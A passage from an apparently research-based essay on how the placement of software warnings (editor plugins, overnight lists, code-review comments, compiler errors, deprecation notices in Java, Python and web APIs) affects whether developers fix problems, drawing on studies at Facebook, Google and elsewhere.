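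All nine pilot participants read FixDroid's warning messages, but eight still wrote insecure code for the encryption task, which had no one-click fix at the time. The researchers added one for the main study. In C-HIP terms, FixDroid's icon drew developers' attention, and the fix made the final step easier.

The main study had 39 participants, a mix of students and developers with apps in Google's store. One group had the full FixDroid plugin, while the other had the plugin's messages and fixes switched off but could still see Android Lint's highlighting. Participants had to encrypt text, connect to a server and query a database. The odds of a secure solution were 19.55 times as high with the full plugin (95% confidence interval 2.42 to 157.84). The share of secure solutions more than doubled for encryption and for the server connection, but hardly changed for the database query.

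Because FixDroid combined an icon, an explanation and a one-click fix, the study can't show how much each contributed. Its sample was also small and self-selected. The researchers sent 210,854 emails to recruit 16 professional developers, and began mentioning security in the invitation because people wanted to know what the plugin did before installing it.

The odds ratios of 56 and 19.55 can't be compared directly, so they don't show that the console is the better place for a warning. The first is based only on tasks in which a warning appeared or would have appeared, while the second is based on every working solution. The studies also used different languages, tasks and comparison groups.

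Editor warnings and console warnings catch different mistakes. If a program reads its encryption mode from a settings file and calls `AES.new(key, settings["mode"])`, an editor plugin may be unable to determine the mode, but the library receives the actual value when the program runs. Editor warnings are better for code that seldom runs. However, each developer has to install the plugin, and a plugin for Android Studio doesn't help someone using another editor.

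One-click fixes can also give outdated advice, a problem that worried the focus groups. For password-based encryption, FixDroid offered to set the number of repeated calculations to 1,000. The PyCrypto study, published a year later, counted anything below 10,000 as insecure. Accepting FixDroid's fix would have removed the icon, but the code would still have failed the later study's security check.

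Developers don't agree on where warnings should appear. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Danilova, Naiakshina and Smith (2020) showed 33 students, researchers and professionals several options, including markers in the editor, compiler output, a separate list, pop-ups and a message when someone submits code. They then surveyed 50 professional developers. No option was the favourite overall, and preferences depended on the situation. They recommend making tools more flexible. That would suit developers' tastes, but it would also let them move a warning somewhere they rarely look.

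## Bug reports at Facebook and Google: overnight lists, code review and the compiler

Facebook and Google have run static-analysis tools on their own code for years, and engineers at both companies have described which warning placements worked and which failed. Their accounts show what developers do with warnings over months of ordinary work, which surveys and short experiments can't. They also cover far more code than the laboratory studies, but neither company set out to run an experiment.

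### Infer's overnight lists

Facebook acquired the static-analysis tool Infer in 2013, along with the startup that developed it, and used it to look for faults that could crash its mobile apps. A typical fault is a null dereference, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) gives an example from the encryption library OpenSSL, in which one function sometimes returns null instead of an object. Code elsewhere called this function and read the result's length without checking for null. Infer found the fault by following a chain of calls five functions deep. A program with such a fault runs normally until the rare case arises, so the fault is as easy to overlook as weak encryption.

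At first, Facebook ran Infer once a night on the entire codebase of its Android app. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers acted on almost none of them. The team believed fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false positives, so developers were apparently leaving real faults in the code.

The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, and to post its findings as comments alongside those of human reviewers. The fix rate rose to over 70%. The analysis was the same in both cases, according to O'Hearn's slides for the keynote *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, which date this lesson to 2014. When Facebook released Infer as open-source software in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80%. By 2019 the company's developers had resolved more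 than 100,000 issues flagged by Infer, most of them through code review.

The result astonished the Infer team but not Facebook's other developers, who gave two explanations. One was the effort of context switching. If a developer building a photo-upload screen receives a report about a null value in the messaging code, they have to stop, work out how the messaging code behaves, fix the bug, and then remember where they were. During code review, developers are already thinking about the code in question. This only helps if the comment arrives quickly, so the team aimed for Infer to finish within 15 to 20 minutes. Distefano and colleagues warn that a comment posted an hour or more after submission could come too late.

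The other explanation was relevance. The right person to fix a fault in old code can be hard to find, since whoever wrote the code may have left the company and someone else who knows the file may have moved to other work. A comment on the change that introduces a fault reaches the person who just wrote that change.

### What changed along with the position

Chance is not a plausible explanation for so few fixes, even though the list was short. If each of 20 issues had a 70% chance of being fixed, the probability of two or fewer fixes would be less than 1 in 20 million. But Facebook didn't randomly assign issues to the list or to code review, and several other things changed at the same time as where the issues appeared.

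| | Overnight list | Comment in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Infer checked | The whole Android app | The change under review |
| Age of the fault | Any age | New, because Infer left out older issues |
| Recipient | A developer whom the Infer team picked | The author of the change |
| Timing | Possibly years after someone wrote the code | Usually within 20 minutes of submission |
| Reviewers who saw the report | None | Everyone reviewing the change |
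| Work needed for a fix | A new change with its own review | Another edit to a change already open |

The age of the faults may have mattered a great deal. An analyser might make 100 reports about new code, of which 80 are real faults and 20 are false positives. Testing and user complaints then reveal half of the real faults, and developers fix them. If the analyser later checks the same code, it makes 60 reports, of which 20 (33%) are false and 40 are real faults that neither testing nor users had revealed. The same analysis can therefore produce a less accurate and less urgent list for old code than for new code. Distefano and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as the same in both deployments, but explain that such rates are very hard to measure in a large, changing codebase.

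Reviewers may also have added some pressure, because an author who ignores a review comment does so in front of the colleagues whose approval they need. Ignoring an item on a private list disappoints the Infer team at most.

In code review, Facebook's fix rate counts a report as fixed when any update to the code change makes the report disappear. Most such updates are probably repairs, but the rate would also include cases where a developer deleted the line or rewrote it in a way that Infer could no longer analyse.

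Facebook's experience shows that lists can work for the right readers. OpenSSL's maintainers fixed all 15 faults the Infer team reported. Facebook's second analyser, Zoncolan, looks for security faults in the code behind its website and still produces lists of everything it finds. Security engineers sort through these on a dashboard and create a task for the product team for each real fault. This is part of their job, so a list doesn't pull them away from other work.

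Zoncolan also checks changes during code review, but only for about a third of its categories of fault. Over six months, these checks prevented 211 severe security faults, and Facebook found another 122 through the lists. Facebook would have missed more than a third of the severe faults if it had relied on code review alone.

Even among warnings shown in the same place, the fix rate depends on the type of fault. Developers fixed only about 50% of the concurrency errors (in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other) that Infer reported in code review comments. They told the team that they valued these reports anyway, because such errors are hard to find by other means.

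An experiment could separate some of these influences by sending every report to the author of the change but delaying a random half until a week after the change was merged into the shared code. The two groups would have the same recipients and the same kinds of fault, so any difference would come from the delay and the extra work of a late fix. Without such a test, the Facebook case is strong evidence for moving bug reports into code review but much weaker evidence about the effect of position alone. This distinction may not matter to a company deciding whether to copy Facebook, since it would get the other changes as well.

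### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google's engineers also began with overnight results. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get the company's developers to use FindBugs, a tool that searches Java programs for patterns that often cause bugs.

In 2006 a small team started running FindBugs every night on all of Google's Java code and showing the results on a central dashboard. Few engineers visited it. The dashboard was outside their usual work, and they found separating new issues from old ones distracting.

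The team next sorted through the new issues by hand and filed bug reports for the most important, much as Facebook's Infer team did later. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a "Fixit" week devoted to FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed.

The Fixit may help explain the fix rate for Facebook's overnight list. Engineers had a week set aside for the warnings, so context switching was less of an obstacle, yet they left 84% of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed unfixed. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix. Faults in old code at Facebook may have been similarly unimportant, in which case showing the warnings in a better place would have helped only to a limited extent. But FindBugs and Infer detect different faults, so the two fix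 rates aren't directly comparable.

For its third attempt, Google's team had FindBugs post comments in code review, where bug reports later worked well at Facebook. The system was meant to show only new issues but sometimes presented old ones as new. Developers could hide false positives and filter comments by the confidence level FindBugs assigned them. The attempt failed because developers stopped trusting FindBugs after too many unhelpful comments. The personal filters also meant that two people working on the same code could see different results. Google dropped the system when it replaced its review tool in 2011.

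### Trust in review comments

Google's later system, Tricorder, also posts comments in code review, but under stricter rules. Sadowski and colleagues count a report as an "effective false positive" if developers see it and take no positive action. A correct report counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it, while an incorrect report doesn't if the developer changes the code anyway to make it easier to read. The definition lets developers judge a tool's accuracy because they are the ones who will stop reading its comments if they find them unhelpful.

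Google allows a check in code review only if fewer than 10% of its reports are effective false positives. Sadowski chose this figure somewhat arbitrarily but found that it suited developers. Each comment has a "Please fix" button, which reviewers click to ask the code's author to act, and a "Not useful" button, which sends a complaint to the team responsible for the check. If too many of the clicks are on "Not useful", the Tricorder team switches the check off until that team has improved it.

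In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while "Not useful" received 250 clicks a day, so about 5% of the clicks were complaints. This measure slightly favours Tricorder, because a comment that a developer ignores without clicking anything is also an effective false positive but isn't counted.

Complaints helped Google's engineers find badly worded messages. In 2014 they introduced a check for calls that gave a text-formatting function too many values. The function filled in only the placeholder `%s`, but developers familiar with similar functions also used others, such as `%d` for a number. They would see as many placeholders as values and conclude that the check was wrong, and about once a week someone filed a complaint. Without changing the analysis or where the message appeared, the team reworded it to explain that the function accepted only `%s`, and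 the complaints stopped.

Developers outside Google also seem to prefer a tool that misses some faults to one that raises many false alarms. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites research by Christakis and Bird in which Microsoft developers ranked having fewer false alarms above finding more faults. It also cites a study of 30 Java projects in which developers fixed security warnings more often when the warnings contained enough information to act on. Facebook tolerates more false alarms for security faults, but it sends Zoncolan's less reliable findings to security engineers before they reach other developers.

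AI review tools now post comments in the same place, and many of their comments would fail Google's 10% test. Lin, Liang and colleagues studied CodeRabbit, a popular tool that uses a language model to review changes on GitHub, in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026). Of the 31,073 comments they analysed, all of which had replies from developers, 36.4% were accepted, 56.3% were rejected and 7.3% led to discussion. Developers rejected as invalid 35.8% of the comments about whether the code worked correctly, for example because the fault didn't exist or the suggestion was beyond the scope of the change.

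These figures don't measure CodeRabbit's overall fix rate, because developers replied to only 9.3% of the 332,693 comments it made on code in the projects that Lin and colleagues studied. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, since those who accept a suggestion can simply change the code. The comments date from September 2023 to September 2025, and developers accepted a growing share of them over time, so current models may do better. Still, the study shows that a comment beside the relevant line won't persuade a developer who thinks it is wrong.

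Where a comment appears within a review may also matter. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, compared 16 AI review tools using more than 22,000 comments from GitHub. Some of these tools post one general comment about a whole change. Others comment on a file, often at its end, so the developer has to work out which lines the comment refers to. The most precise tools attach each comment to a particular block of changed lines. Their comments were more likely to lead to code changes, as were short comments and those that contained code.

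This agrees with the results of the Google Maps study. But the AI review tools also differed in their models and instructions, and a single file-level tool produced 19,549 of the comments, so the comparison is partly between particular products. Developers were also more likely to act on a review they had requested than on an automatic one, perhaps partly because people who request a review already intend to use it.

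Counting resolved comments is an even less reliable guide to repairs than Facebook's fix rate, because a developer can close a comment thread without repairing anything. At Facebook, the fault at least had to disappear from Infer's next report. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. That figure is similar to Infer's, but it doesn't show that developers repaired a similar share of faults.

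### Checks that stop the build

While FindBugs was failing, Google had more success with compilers. When a compiler finds a problem, it can issue a warning and still produce a working program, or issue an error and produce no program. The team responsible for Clang, Google's C++ compiler, found that the company's developers ignored warnings, so it introduced its new checks as errors, which prevented developers from running or sharing their code until they had dealt with the problem.

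Google's engineers chose to show problems in the compiler partly because all of Google's developers use the same system to build their programs. They would have preferred to show problems even earlier, in the editor, but the developers use many different editors and would not have accepted a compulsory one.

A new error would have stopped work on every project that already contained the fault, so the engineers removed existing cases first. Error Prone, their tool for Java, started with a check on the function `checkNotNull`, which takes a value and a message, and stops the program with that message if the value is null. Some developers had written the arguments in the wrong order, as in `checkNotNull("uid was null", uid)`. The function then tested the message, which is never null, and did not catch a null `uid`.

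To introduce this check, the team ran it over all of Google's Java code and generated a fix for every case. Another internal tool split the fixes into small changes, tested them and sent each to the team that owned the code. Once the owners had approved every change, Google turned on the error. Of the developers who received such fixes, 57% said they were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% complained of busywork.

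This was still a campaign to repair old code, like the Fixit, but developers now had to approve a finished repair instead of investigating a warning and writing one. Bloomberg's engineers recently used an AI agent in a similar way. According to *Pomona* (2026), the agent turned items from a team's backlog into 39 small changes, and the team accepted 32 of them. Most of the changes were simple, and team members had requested six of them, so the 82% acceptance rate doesn't show how the team would treat fixes for whatever faults an analyser found. Still, the result suggests that a list is more useful to an agent that writes repairs than to a developer busy with something else.

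Google sets a much higher standard for a compiler error than for a review comment.

| | Compiler error | Review comment |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Fewer than 10% |
| Repair | Easy, and automatic if possible | May need time and thought, but the comment must give guidance |
| Subject | Only whether the code is correct | Also style and simplification |
| Faults already in the codebase | Google fixes them all first | They can remain |

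Some serious faults do not meet the standard for a compiler error, for example because fixing them means restructuring the program. Google reports these faults in code review, where the code's author can decide what to do. Minor problems also belong there. A developer looking for a bug might temporarily disable part of a program, leaving code that can never run. A compiler error about unreachable code would interrupt the search, but the same message in review would be a useful reminder to tidy up.

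Google's engineers also surveyed developers on what they thought of the problems these checks had found. Some had recently run into a compiler error, and others had received a fix for the same problem in code already in the codebase.

| Developers' rating | Problems found at compile time | Problems in checked-in code |
|---|---|---|
| "Real problem" | 74% | 21% |
| "Critical" | 6% | 0% |

Sadowski and colleagues attribute the difference to a "survivor effect". Checked-in code has already been through tests and review, and perhaps months of use, so most of its worst faults are gone. The same process is at work in the example of the 100 reports, and it supports the suspicion that the faults on Facebook's overnight list were less important than those in new code.

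The survey doesn't test this directly, however, because it recorded opinions. People whose program wouldn't build may have judged the problem more real because it had stopped them. Old faults can also be harmful despite a low rating. While introducing another check, Google's engineers found 31 cases in which a calculation always gave zero because someone had apparently changed the type of a number. The affected programs compiled without warnings, and their developers had not noticed the fault.

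### Turning warnings into errors

Most teams can tell their compiler to treat warnings as errors, even though they can't clean up a whole company's code before introducing a check. The option, `-Werror` in the C and C++ compilers GCC and Clang, forces developers to respond to warnings and keeps the output clean, so a new problem is easy to notice.

The disadvantage of treating warnings as errors is that compiler warnings rarely meet Google's standard for errors. A developer who disables one line to track down a bug may leave a variable unused, and the program then won't build until they remove the variable too. A new compiler version may add warnings, so code that built yesterday can fail today although nobody has changed it. Many compilers also warn about deprecated functions, so a notice that a function will be removed in the future can stop the program from building now.

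A common compromise is to apply the strict setting only on the shared server that builds and tests each change. Developers can experiment freely on their own machines but must fix every warning before their change joins the shared code. *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026), a report on a C++ project in physics, recommends this because developers often check only whether the server reports success and never open the log that contains the warnings. It also advises fixing all existing warnings immediately, so that developers don't get used to ignoring them. If there are too many to fix at once, it suggests counting the warnings of each type and starting with the rarest, which a team can clear quickly. The report acknowledges that the evidence for the value of compiler warnings is mostly anecdotal.

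Forcing developers to respond to a warning also gives them a reason to silence it. In Pylint, an analyser for Python, a developer can write the comment `# pylint: disable=invalid-name` beside a badly named function, and Pylint will no longer report the name. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 such suppressions in 46 open-source projects. Common reasons included false positives, unclear messages and settings that didn't suit the project.

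In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning. These leftovers are usually harmless, but a suppression that covers a whole file also applies to code added later. Among 1,537 suppressions whose history the researchers traced, 59 may have accidentally hidden at least 184 later warnings. Java developers have been working on a remedy, and Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, was replying to a proposal for a compiler warning about suppressions that have nothing to suppress.

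Hu and colleagues' study shows that a clean build is poor evidence that developers have fixed everything, because the analyser reports success whether they repaired the code or suppressed the warning. The study didn't compare strict projects with lenient ones, so it can't show that treating warnings as errors leads to more suppressions.

Dropping unreliable types of warning would reduce the need for suppressions, but it is hard to know which to drop. Kószó, Aladics and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports*, tracked warnings through the history of 102 Java projects. They classed a warning as actionable if it disappeared when someone changed the code around it, and as non-actionable if it persisted. For the analyser PMD, 231 of 283 rules (82%) produced warnings of both kinds. A rule that developers ignore in one place may therefore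 be useful in another. However, some warnings may have persisted only because nobody on the project ran PMD.

### How people use compiler errors

Compiler errors prompt action more reliably than any other warning discussed so far, because developers can't run the program without responding to them. But developers may still not understand the messages. To study this, Barik, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, tracked the eye movements of 56 software engineering students as they tried to fix ten errors in a Java library, with up to five minutes for each. The researchers chose types of error that had taken up the most developer time at Google in an earlier study.

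The students did read the error messages. Depending on the task, between 13% and 25% of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) were on error messages, a large share given that most tasks had only one or two short messages. The messages were hard to read. Fixations averaged 419 milliseconds on error messages and 394 on program code, compared with 275 for ordinary English prose in earlier research. Barik and colleagues suggest that error messages are difficult because they mix English with code, so readers have to switch back and forth between the two.

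In one task, all 55 students with a recorded result fixed an error about mismatched types, but in another, only two fixed an error involving a misspelled method name. The researchers had changed the name of the `subList` method in a class called `LazyList` to `sublist`, with a lowercase "l". An `@Override` annotation above the method marked it as replacing an inherited method. The compiler found no inherited method called `sublist` and reported an error.

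Forty-seven students cleared the error without correcting the name. They either deleted the annotation, which was one of the automatic fixes the editor offered, or added an empty method called `sublist` to the parent class. The program then compiled, but any code that called `subList` would get the inherited version instead of the one written for `LazyList`. The annotation was there to catch this mistake, so students who clicked the offered fix removed the safeguard and left the fault. One-click fixes for insecure encryption carry the same risk.

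Another message directed students to the wrong place, because a problem can become visible some distance from its cause. Barik and colleagues had deleted a method called `isEmpty` from a parent class, and the compiler reported that two of its child classes lacked the method. Forty-nine students added it to both child classes, and only one restored it to the parent. Barik and colleagues think that many more would have succeeded if the message had named the parent class. But the compiler had no record of the deletion, so it couldn't easily have identified the parent class as the source of the error.

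Wrong solutions took an average of 20 seconds longer than correct ones, so carelessness doesn't explain these failures. Students who kept returning to the message were less likely to succeed, which suggests they found it hard to understand. But how often they returned to it accounted for only about 16% of the variation in success, so other difficulties mattered too.

The participants had an average of 1.4 years of professional experience and were working on code they didn't know, without access to the web. Developers who knew the library might have spotted the misspelling at once. The study also covered only errors that participants had been asked to fix, so it can't show whether people read compiler warnings they are free to ignore. Google's experience suggests that many do not.

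## Deprecation notices in Java

A library's maintainers add a deprecation notice to advise developers to stop using a function that still works but may disappear in a later version. Java has had such notices since 1997. They appear in the documentation, in the editor and in the compiler's output, so Java is a good test of whether putting a warning in the right places is enough to change developers' behaviour.

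### One deprecated call in three places

Suppose a music program lets the user select several songs from a list. It fetches the selected songs with `Object[] values = jlist.getSelectedValues();`, a line from *Notifications and Warnings*, a guide by Oracle, the company that leads Java's development. Java's maintainers have since replaced this method with `getSelectedValuesList()`.

| Place | What the developer sees |
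|---|---|
| Reference page | The label "Deprecated" and the name of the replacement |
| Editor | The method's name with a line through it: ~~getSelectedValues~~ |
| Compiler, by default | A note that the file uses a deprecated API |
| Compiler, with the option `-Xlint:deprecation` | The line number, the code and the name of the deprecated method |

The default compiler note could give more context, because developers must compile again with the extra option to learn which line it concerns. Even the detailed version doesn't say why the feature is deprecated or what to use instead, so they still have to open the reference page. Java does at least print a note by default, whereas Python hides many of its deprecation warnings.

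The change is small. The new method has a different name and returns a list instead of an array, so any later code that uses `values.length` has to use `values.size()` instead.

### How often developers react

Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2019), in *To react, or not to react*, tracked the use of 50 popular Java libraries in 297,254 projects on GitHub, with code from 1997 to 2017. They started from 135,729 project files, so the 297,254 figure probably counts a project once for each library it used. Deprecation affected only 9,317 projects (3%), which contained 165,216 uses of deprecated methods.

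| What developers did | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left the call in place | 146,076 | 88.4% |
| Switched to another library | 15,236 | 9.2% |
| Went back to an older version of the library | 2,134 | 1.3% |
| Deleted the call without replacing it | 1,015 | 0.6% |
| Wrote their own replacement | 702 | 0.4% |
| Used the recommended replacement | 36 | 0.02% |
| Used Java's own library instead | 17 | 0.01% |

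Returning to an older version gets rid of the notice but keeps the old code, much like suppressing a warning.

The smaller numbers in the table are doubtful. Sawant and colleagues also examined 380 uses by hand and found that developers had left 76% unchanged and adopted the recommended replacement in 12 cases. The automatic count found only 36 such replacements in total, and a random sample of 380 uses would almost never include 12 of them, so either the sample was unrepresentative or the automatic count missed some. Doing nothing was by far the most common response in both counts.

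Many developers may not have seen the notice in their editor. In 55% of the cases without a reaction, nobody changed the file again, so developers may have had no reason to open it. Even without those cases, developers ignored about 77% of the deprecated calls, which suggests that poor visibility is only part of the explanation.

A notice also reaches only developers who use a version of the library that includes it. For each of the 50 libraries, at most 13% of projects moved to a newer version. Maintainers who deprecate a function in version 5 can't reach developers who stay on version 4, wherever they put the notice.

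The 88% figure doesn't measure the effect of the notices, because the study had no comparison group without them. Sawant and colleagues cite research on Pharo, a much smaller programming community, where more developers reacted to changes marked as deprecated than to unmarked ones. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, also found that explicit deprecation draws faster and more frequent reactions than silent removal. Notices therefore seem to increase a reaction rate that is low without them.

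*A Mining-Software-Repository study on deprecated API usages* (Cassieri, Romano and Scanniello, 2025) examined 14 of the most popular Java applications on GitHub. Developers removed deprecated calls promptly in only half of the applications. Senior contributors made most of the removals but also added most of the new uses, so inexperience is probably not the main problem.

### Why developers keep the old call

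Sawant and colleagues also surveyed 79 Java developers about why they don't react to deprecation. The most common reason, chosen by 53.4%, was that no suitable alternative existed, for example because the replacement was too complicated or not good enough. The second, chosen by 49%, was that the change was expensive and time-consuming. The third was that the library rarely releases new versions, so developers have plenty of time and little incentive to change. Fewer cited not knowing about the deprecation.

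These answers call for some caution because 69% of respondents in the same survey said they replaced deprecated calls as recommended, which is hard to reconcile with the code on GitHub. Respondents may have described what they thought they should do. However, most worked on proprietary software, so they may have behaved differently from the developers whose code is on GitHub.

Missing documentation does not fully explain the complaint about alternatives either. Every ignored notice in the hand-checked sample named a replacement. Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli studied 25,357 projects in an earlier paper, *On the reaction to deprecation of clients of 4+1 popular Java APIs*. Few developers reacted to deprecation, and most of those who did deleted the call instead of replacing it, despite carefully written documentation. Naming a replacement saves developers the search for an alternative, but they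 still have to switch to it.

The work needed to replace deprecated code varies widely. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (Mahmud, Che and Yang, 2026) examined 1,000 deprecated parts of Android's API. About 14% had no recommended replacement, and 28% needed more than one. For instance, an app that lists a phone's network connections with `getAllNetworkInfo()` has to call `getAllNetworks()` and then ask for information about each network separately. About a third of the migrations were easier because the replacement kept the same inputs and type of result, as when `getCurrentHour()` became `getHour()`.

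Even the easy changes can make an app's code longer. Mahmud and colleagues examined 4,336 updates on GitHub and found that developers typically made the app check the phone's Android version, then call the new function on recent phones and the old one on the rest. Developers who follow the advice this way keep the deprecated call and now have two paths to test. The study covers only updates that developers made, so it doesn't measure how many notices they ignored.

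Language models may reduce the work of replacing deprecated code. In a test with 156 Android updates, a model made 139 correctly when given the replacement's name and the surrounding code, and 147 when the prompt also described how developers usually make that kind of change. Using a model this way resembles Google's practice of sending developers finished fixes to approve. It would help less with developers who object that the replacement lacks something they need.

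### Java 9's marker for planned removal

Java's designers instead attributed the inaction to confusion over what a notice meant. Java's maintainers had removed very few deprecated functions, so some developers believed they would never remove any, while others expected all of them to be removed. Marks (2014) wrote in *JEP 277*, a proposal to change the mechanism, that "everybody was confused about what deprecation actually meant, and nobody took it seriously."

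The same notice also covered very different problems. Marks (2021), in *Deprecation Overview*, contrasts `Thread.suspend`, which is dangerous because it can freeze a program, with methods that the maintainers deprecated only to tidy up names. Editors show both with the same strikethrough.

Since Java 9, released in 2017, maintainers have been able to write `@Deprecated(since="9", forRemoval=true)` above a function they intend to remove. The compiler then prints a separate "removal" warning, which includes the line number even without extra compiler options.

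The new warning also appears where developers have suppressed the ordinary one. Suppose the developer of the music program suppresses the ordinary notice for `getSelectedValues()`, and Java's maintainers later decide to remove the method. If that suppression also covered removal warnings, the program could break without the developer learning of the plan. Java therefore requires a separate suppression, `@SuppressWarnings("removal")`, for the more serious warning.

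Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study of whether this changed developers' behaviour. Sawant and colleagues' data end in 2017, too early to test it, but they compared libraries with different policies and found that the threat of removal made little difference. Developers left more than 80% of deprecated calls unchanged for four of the seven libraries that regularly removed deprecated functions, but replaced over half of them for two libraries that never removed anything. Many projects can ignore a planned removal by staying on an old version, so a clearer announcement may not change much for them.

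Java's maintainers did change their own behaviour. In Java 11 they marked Nashorn, a component for running JavaScript, for removal, and they removed it in Java 15. Their usual policy is to give at least a year's notice. But Marks ends his list of ways to announce a removal, from mailing lists to podcasts, by remarking that "notification is never good enough, since some people are always surprised".

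Marks, in *clean up removal warnings from build*, reports that removal warnings added about 350 messages to the build of Java itself, so the team temporarily switched them off. The recommended remedy in most cases was to suppress the warnings individually. Suppression may have been reasonable for developers who had to keep the old functions working until the removal date, but it means that a fall in the number of warnings would be poor evidence that developers had stopped using those functions.

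A longer-running case involves `sun.misc.Unsafe`, an internal part of Java that lets programs read and write memory directly, without the usual safety checks. The compiler has warned since 2006 that this code may disappear, and developers cannot suppress the warning, according to *JEP 471*, a plan from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java. Many libraries used `sun.misc.Unsafe` anyway. When the maintainers proposed removing its 79 memory-access methods, OpenJDK's *Draft JEP* predicted that this would affect libraries.

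Developers had a good reason to wait, since Java didn't have standard replacements for all of these methods until version 22, in 2024. In version 23, the maintainers marked the methods for removal. They then planned a message that appears when a running program first uses one, which Reinhold (2024) announced in *New candidate JEP*. The message appears even in programs that nobody has recompiled, but the people who see it are often just running the application and usually can't rewrite the libraries inside it. One developer complained in OpenJDK's bug tracker that most applications would probably just add the setting that silences the message, but gave no count to support this prediction.

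### When ignoring a notice is reasonable

Ignoring a deprecation notice can be the right decision. Suppose replacing `getSelectedValues()` takes 30 minutes, including testing, and there is a 5% chance that Java will ever remove it. If replacing it after removal would take an hour, the expected repair time from waiting is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes. Changing working code also risks breaking it.

Much of the inaction on GitHub fits this description. None of the ignored notices that Sawant and colleagues checked by hand concerned security or performance, and many of the 50 libraries had never removed a deprecated function. The 88% should therefore not be read as a count of bad decisions. But the calculation leaves out the combined effect of putting off many such changes. A project with hundreds of deprecated calls may need so much work to upgrade that it stays on an old version and misses later security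 fixes.

Waiting to act on a safety warning can harm people other than the developer. If Java removes a method, the developer who waited does the repair, but if someone steals the table of medical answers encrypted in ECB mode, the patients suffer most of the harm. Suppose the chance of theft is also 5%, the harm to patients is equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, and the developer would spend one hour dealing with the leak. The expected loss from waiting is then about 50 hours overall, but only 3 minutes for the developer. Moving the warning closer to the code makes it easier to notice, but doesn't change how much time the developer can expect to lose by waiting.

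Maintainers therefore need to do more than place a safety warning well. They can describe who would be harmed. Over 60% of the surveyed developers said an important reason would lead them to react, although stated intentions predicted behaviour poorly elsewhere in the same survey. Maintainers can also supply a working replacement and keep safety warnings visibly separate from notices about renamed methods. If the harm is serious enough, they can make the unsafe call fail, as Google does with compiler errors.

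The 88% figure shouldn't be applied to safety warnings, because deprecation notices mostly concern older code that works. In the PyCrypto experiment, developers fixed 8 of 11 weak choices after a warning, but they had just written the code and no users depended on it.

The logging library Log4j is closer to a real safety case. Its maintainers announced the end of support for version 1 in 2015, and that version has known security holes that can endanger users of any program containing it. In *Do Developers Depend on Deprecated Library Versions?*, Yoshioka, Lertbanjongngam and colleagues (2025) found 404 projects that used version 1 after the announcement. Of these, 66% were new adopters, and only 44 projects moved to version 2. However, the announcement concerned the whole library and added no new warnings to individual calls. A developer copying an old example could easily have missed it,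 so the case is better evidence against warnings placed far from the code than against warnings placed at the call itself.

### Web APIs

Developers get no compiler warning when part of a web API they use is deprecated. For example, a travel app might get weather forecasts from another company's server. The app's compiler has no information about that server, so the app builds without a warning even if the company plans to shut the service down next week. The developers also can't keep an old copy of the service, as they could with a Java library.

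Web API providers often make breaking changes without a deprecation notice. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) studied machine-readable descriptions of 1,368 web APIs and found 251 versions with changes that could break existing programs. For 87.3% of those versions, the provider had deprecated nothing in the previous version. Of the 219 APIs with deprecated parts, 45% gave replacement messages for every affected operation. The descriptions may miss announcements that providers made by email or on a blog.

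Only 3 of the 219 APIs could warn developers at the time of a call, through an error code or a special header (a line of information sent with the server's reply). A header is the nearest equivalent to a compiler warning, but it is easier to miss. The travel app reads the forecast and discards the rest of the reply, so its developers see the notice only if they have written code to look for it.

Providers can also use a brownout, a more forceful option in which they briefly switch off the old service before removing it permanently. Programs that rely on the service then fail while their developers still have time to fix them. In their review, Chen and colleagues find that brownouts suit web APIs well, because the provider controls the server. The failures alert even developers who never read the documentation. The drawback is that users are affected too. Users of a weather app, for example,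 lose their forecasts during the brownout, although they never saw the notice and can't change the code.

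## Python's deprecation warnings and the urllib3 removal

Python prints its deprecation warnings while a program runs, so the first person to see one may be a customer who doesn't program. Java's compiler prints them while someone is building the program, and that person can usually change the code, but most Python programs have no comparable step. Python's maintainers have twice changed who sees these warnings by default.

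### Who sees a warning

Coghlan (2017) explains the problem in *PEP 565*, a Python Enhancement Proposal, with an imaginary tool called `devtool` that a programmer uses to check a project. Every time it runs, the output starts with a warning that a line inside `devtool` uses `async` as a variable name, which Python 3.7 would no longer allow. The programmer didn't write `devtool`, so the most useful thing they can do is report the problem to its developers. Such a warning would be even less useful to someone using a photo organiser written in Python.

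Python's maintainers hid deprecation warnings by default in versions 2.7 and 3.2. They expected developers to see the warnings during testing, so they made `unittest`, Python's built-in test runner, switch them back on. But nobody explicitly asked the developers of other test runners to do the same, and many of those runners kept the warnings hidden. People who wrote short scripts without tests no longer saw the warnings.

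Version 3.7 partly reversed the change. Python again shows deprecation warnings caused by code in the file the user runs directly, or by code the user types at the interactive prompt. Coghlan reasoned that such code is unlikely to have tests. Python still hides warnings caused by imported modules.

By default, Python hides the related `PendingDeprecationWarning` everywhere and shows `FutureWarning` everywhere. Coghlan recommends `FutureWarning` for messages that an application's users should see, such as a notice that a setting in their configuration file is out of date.

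### One warning in three situations

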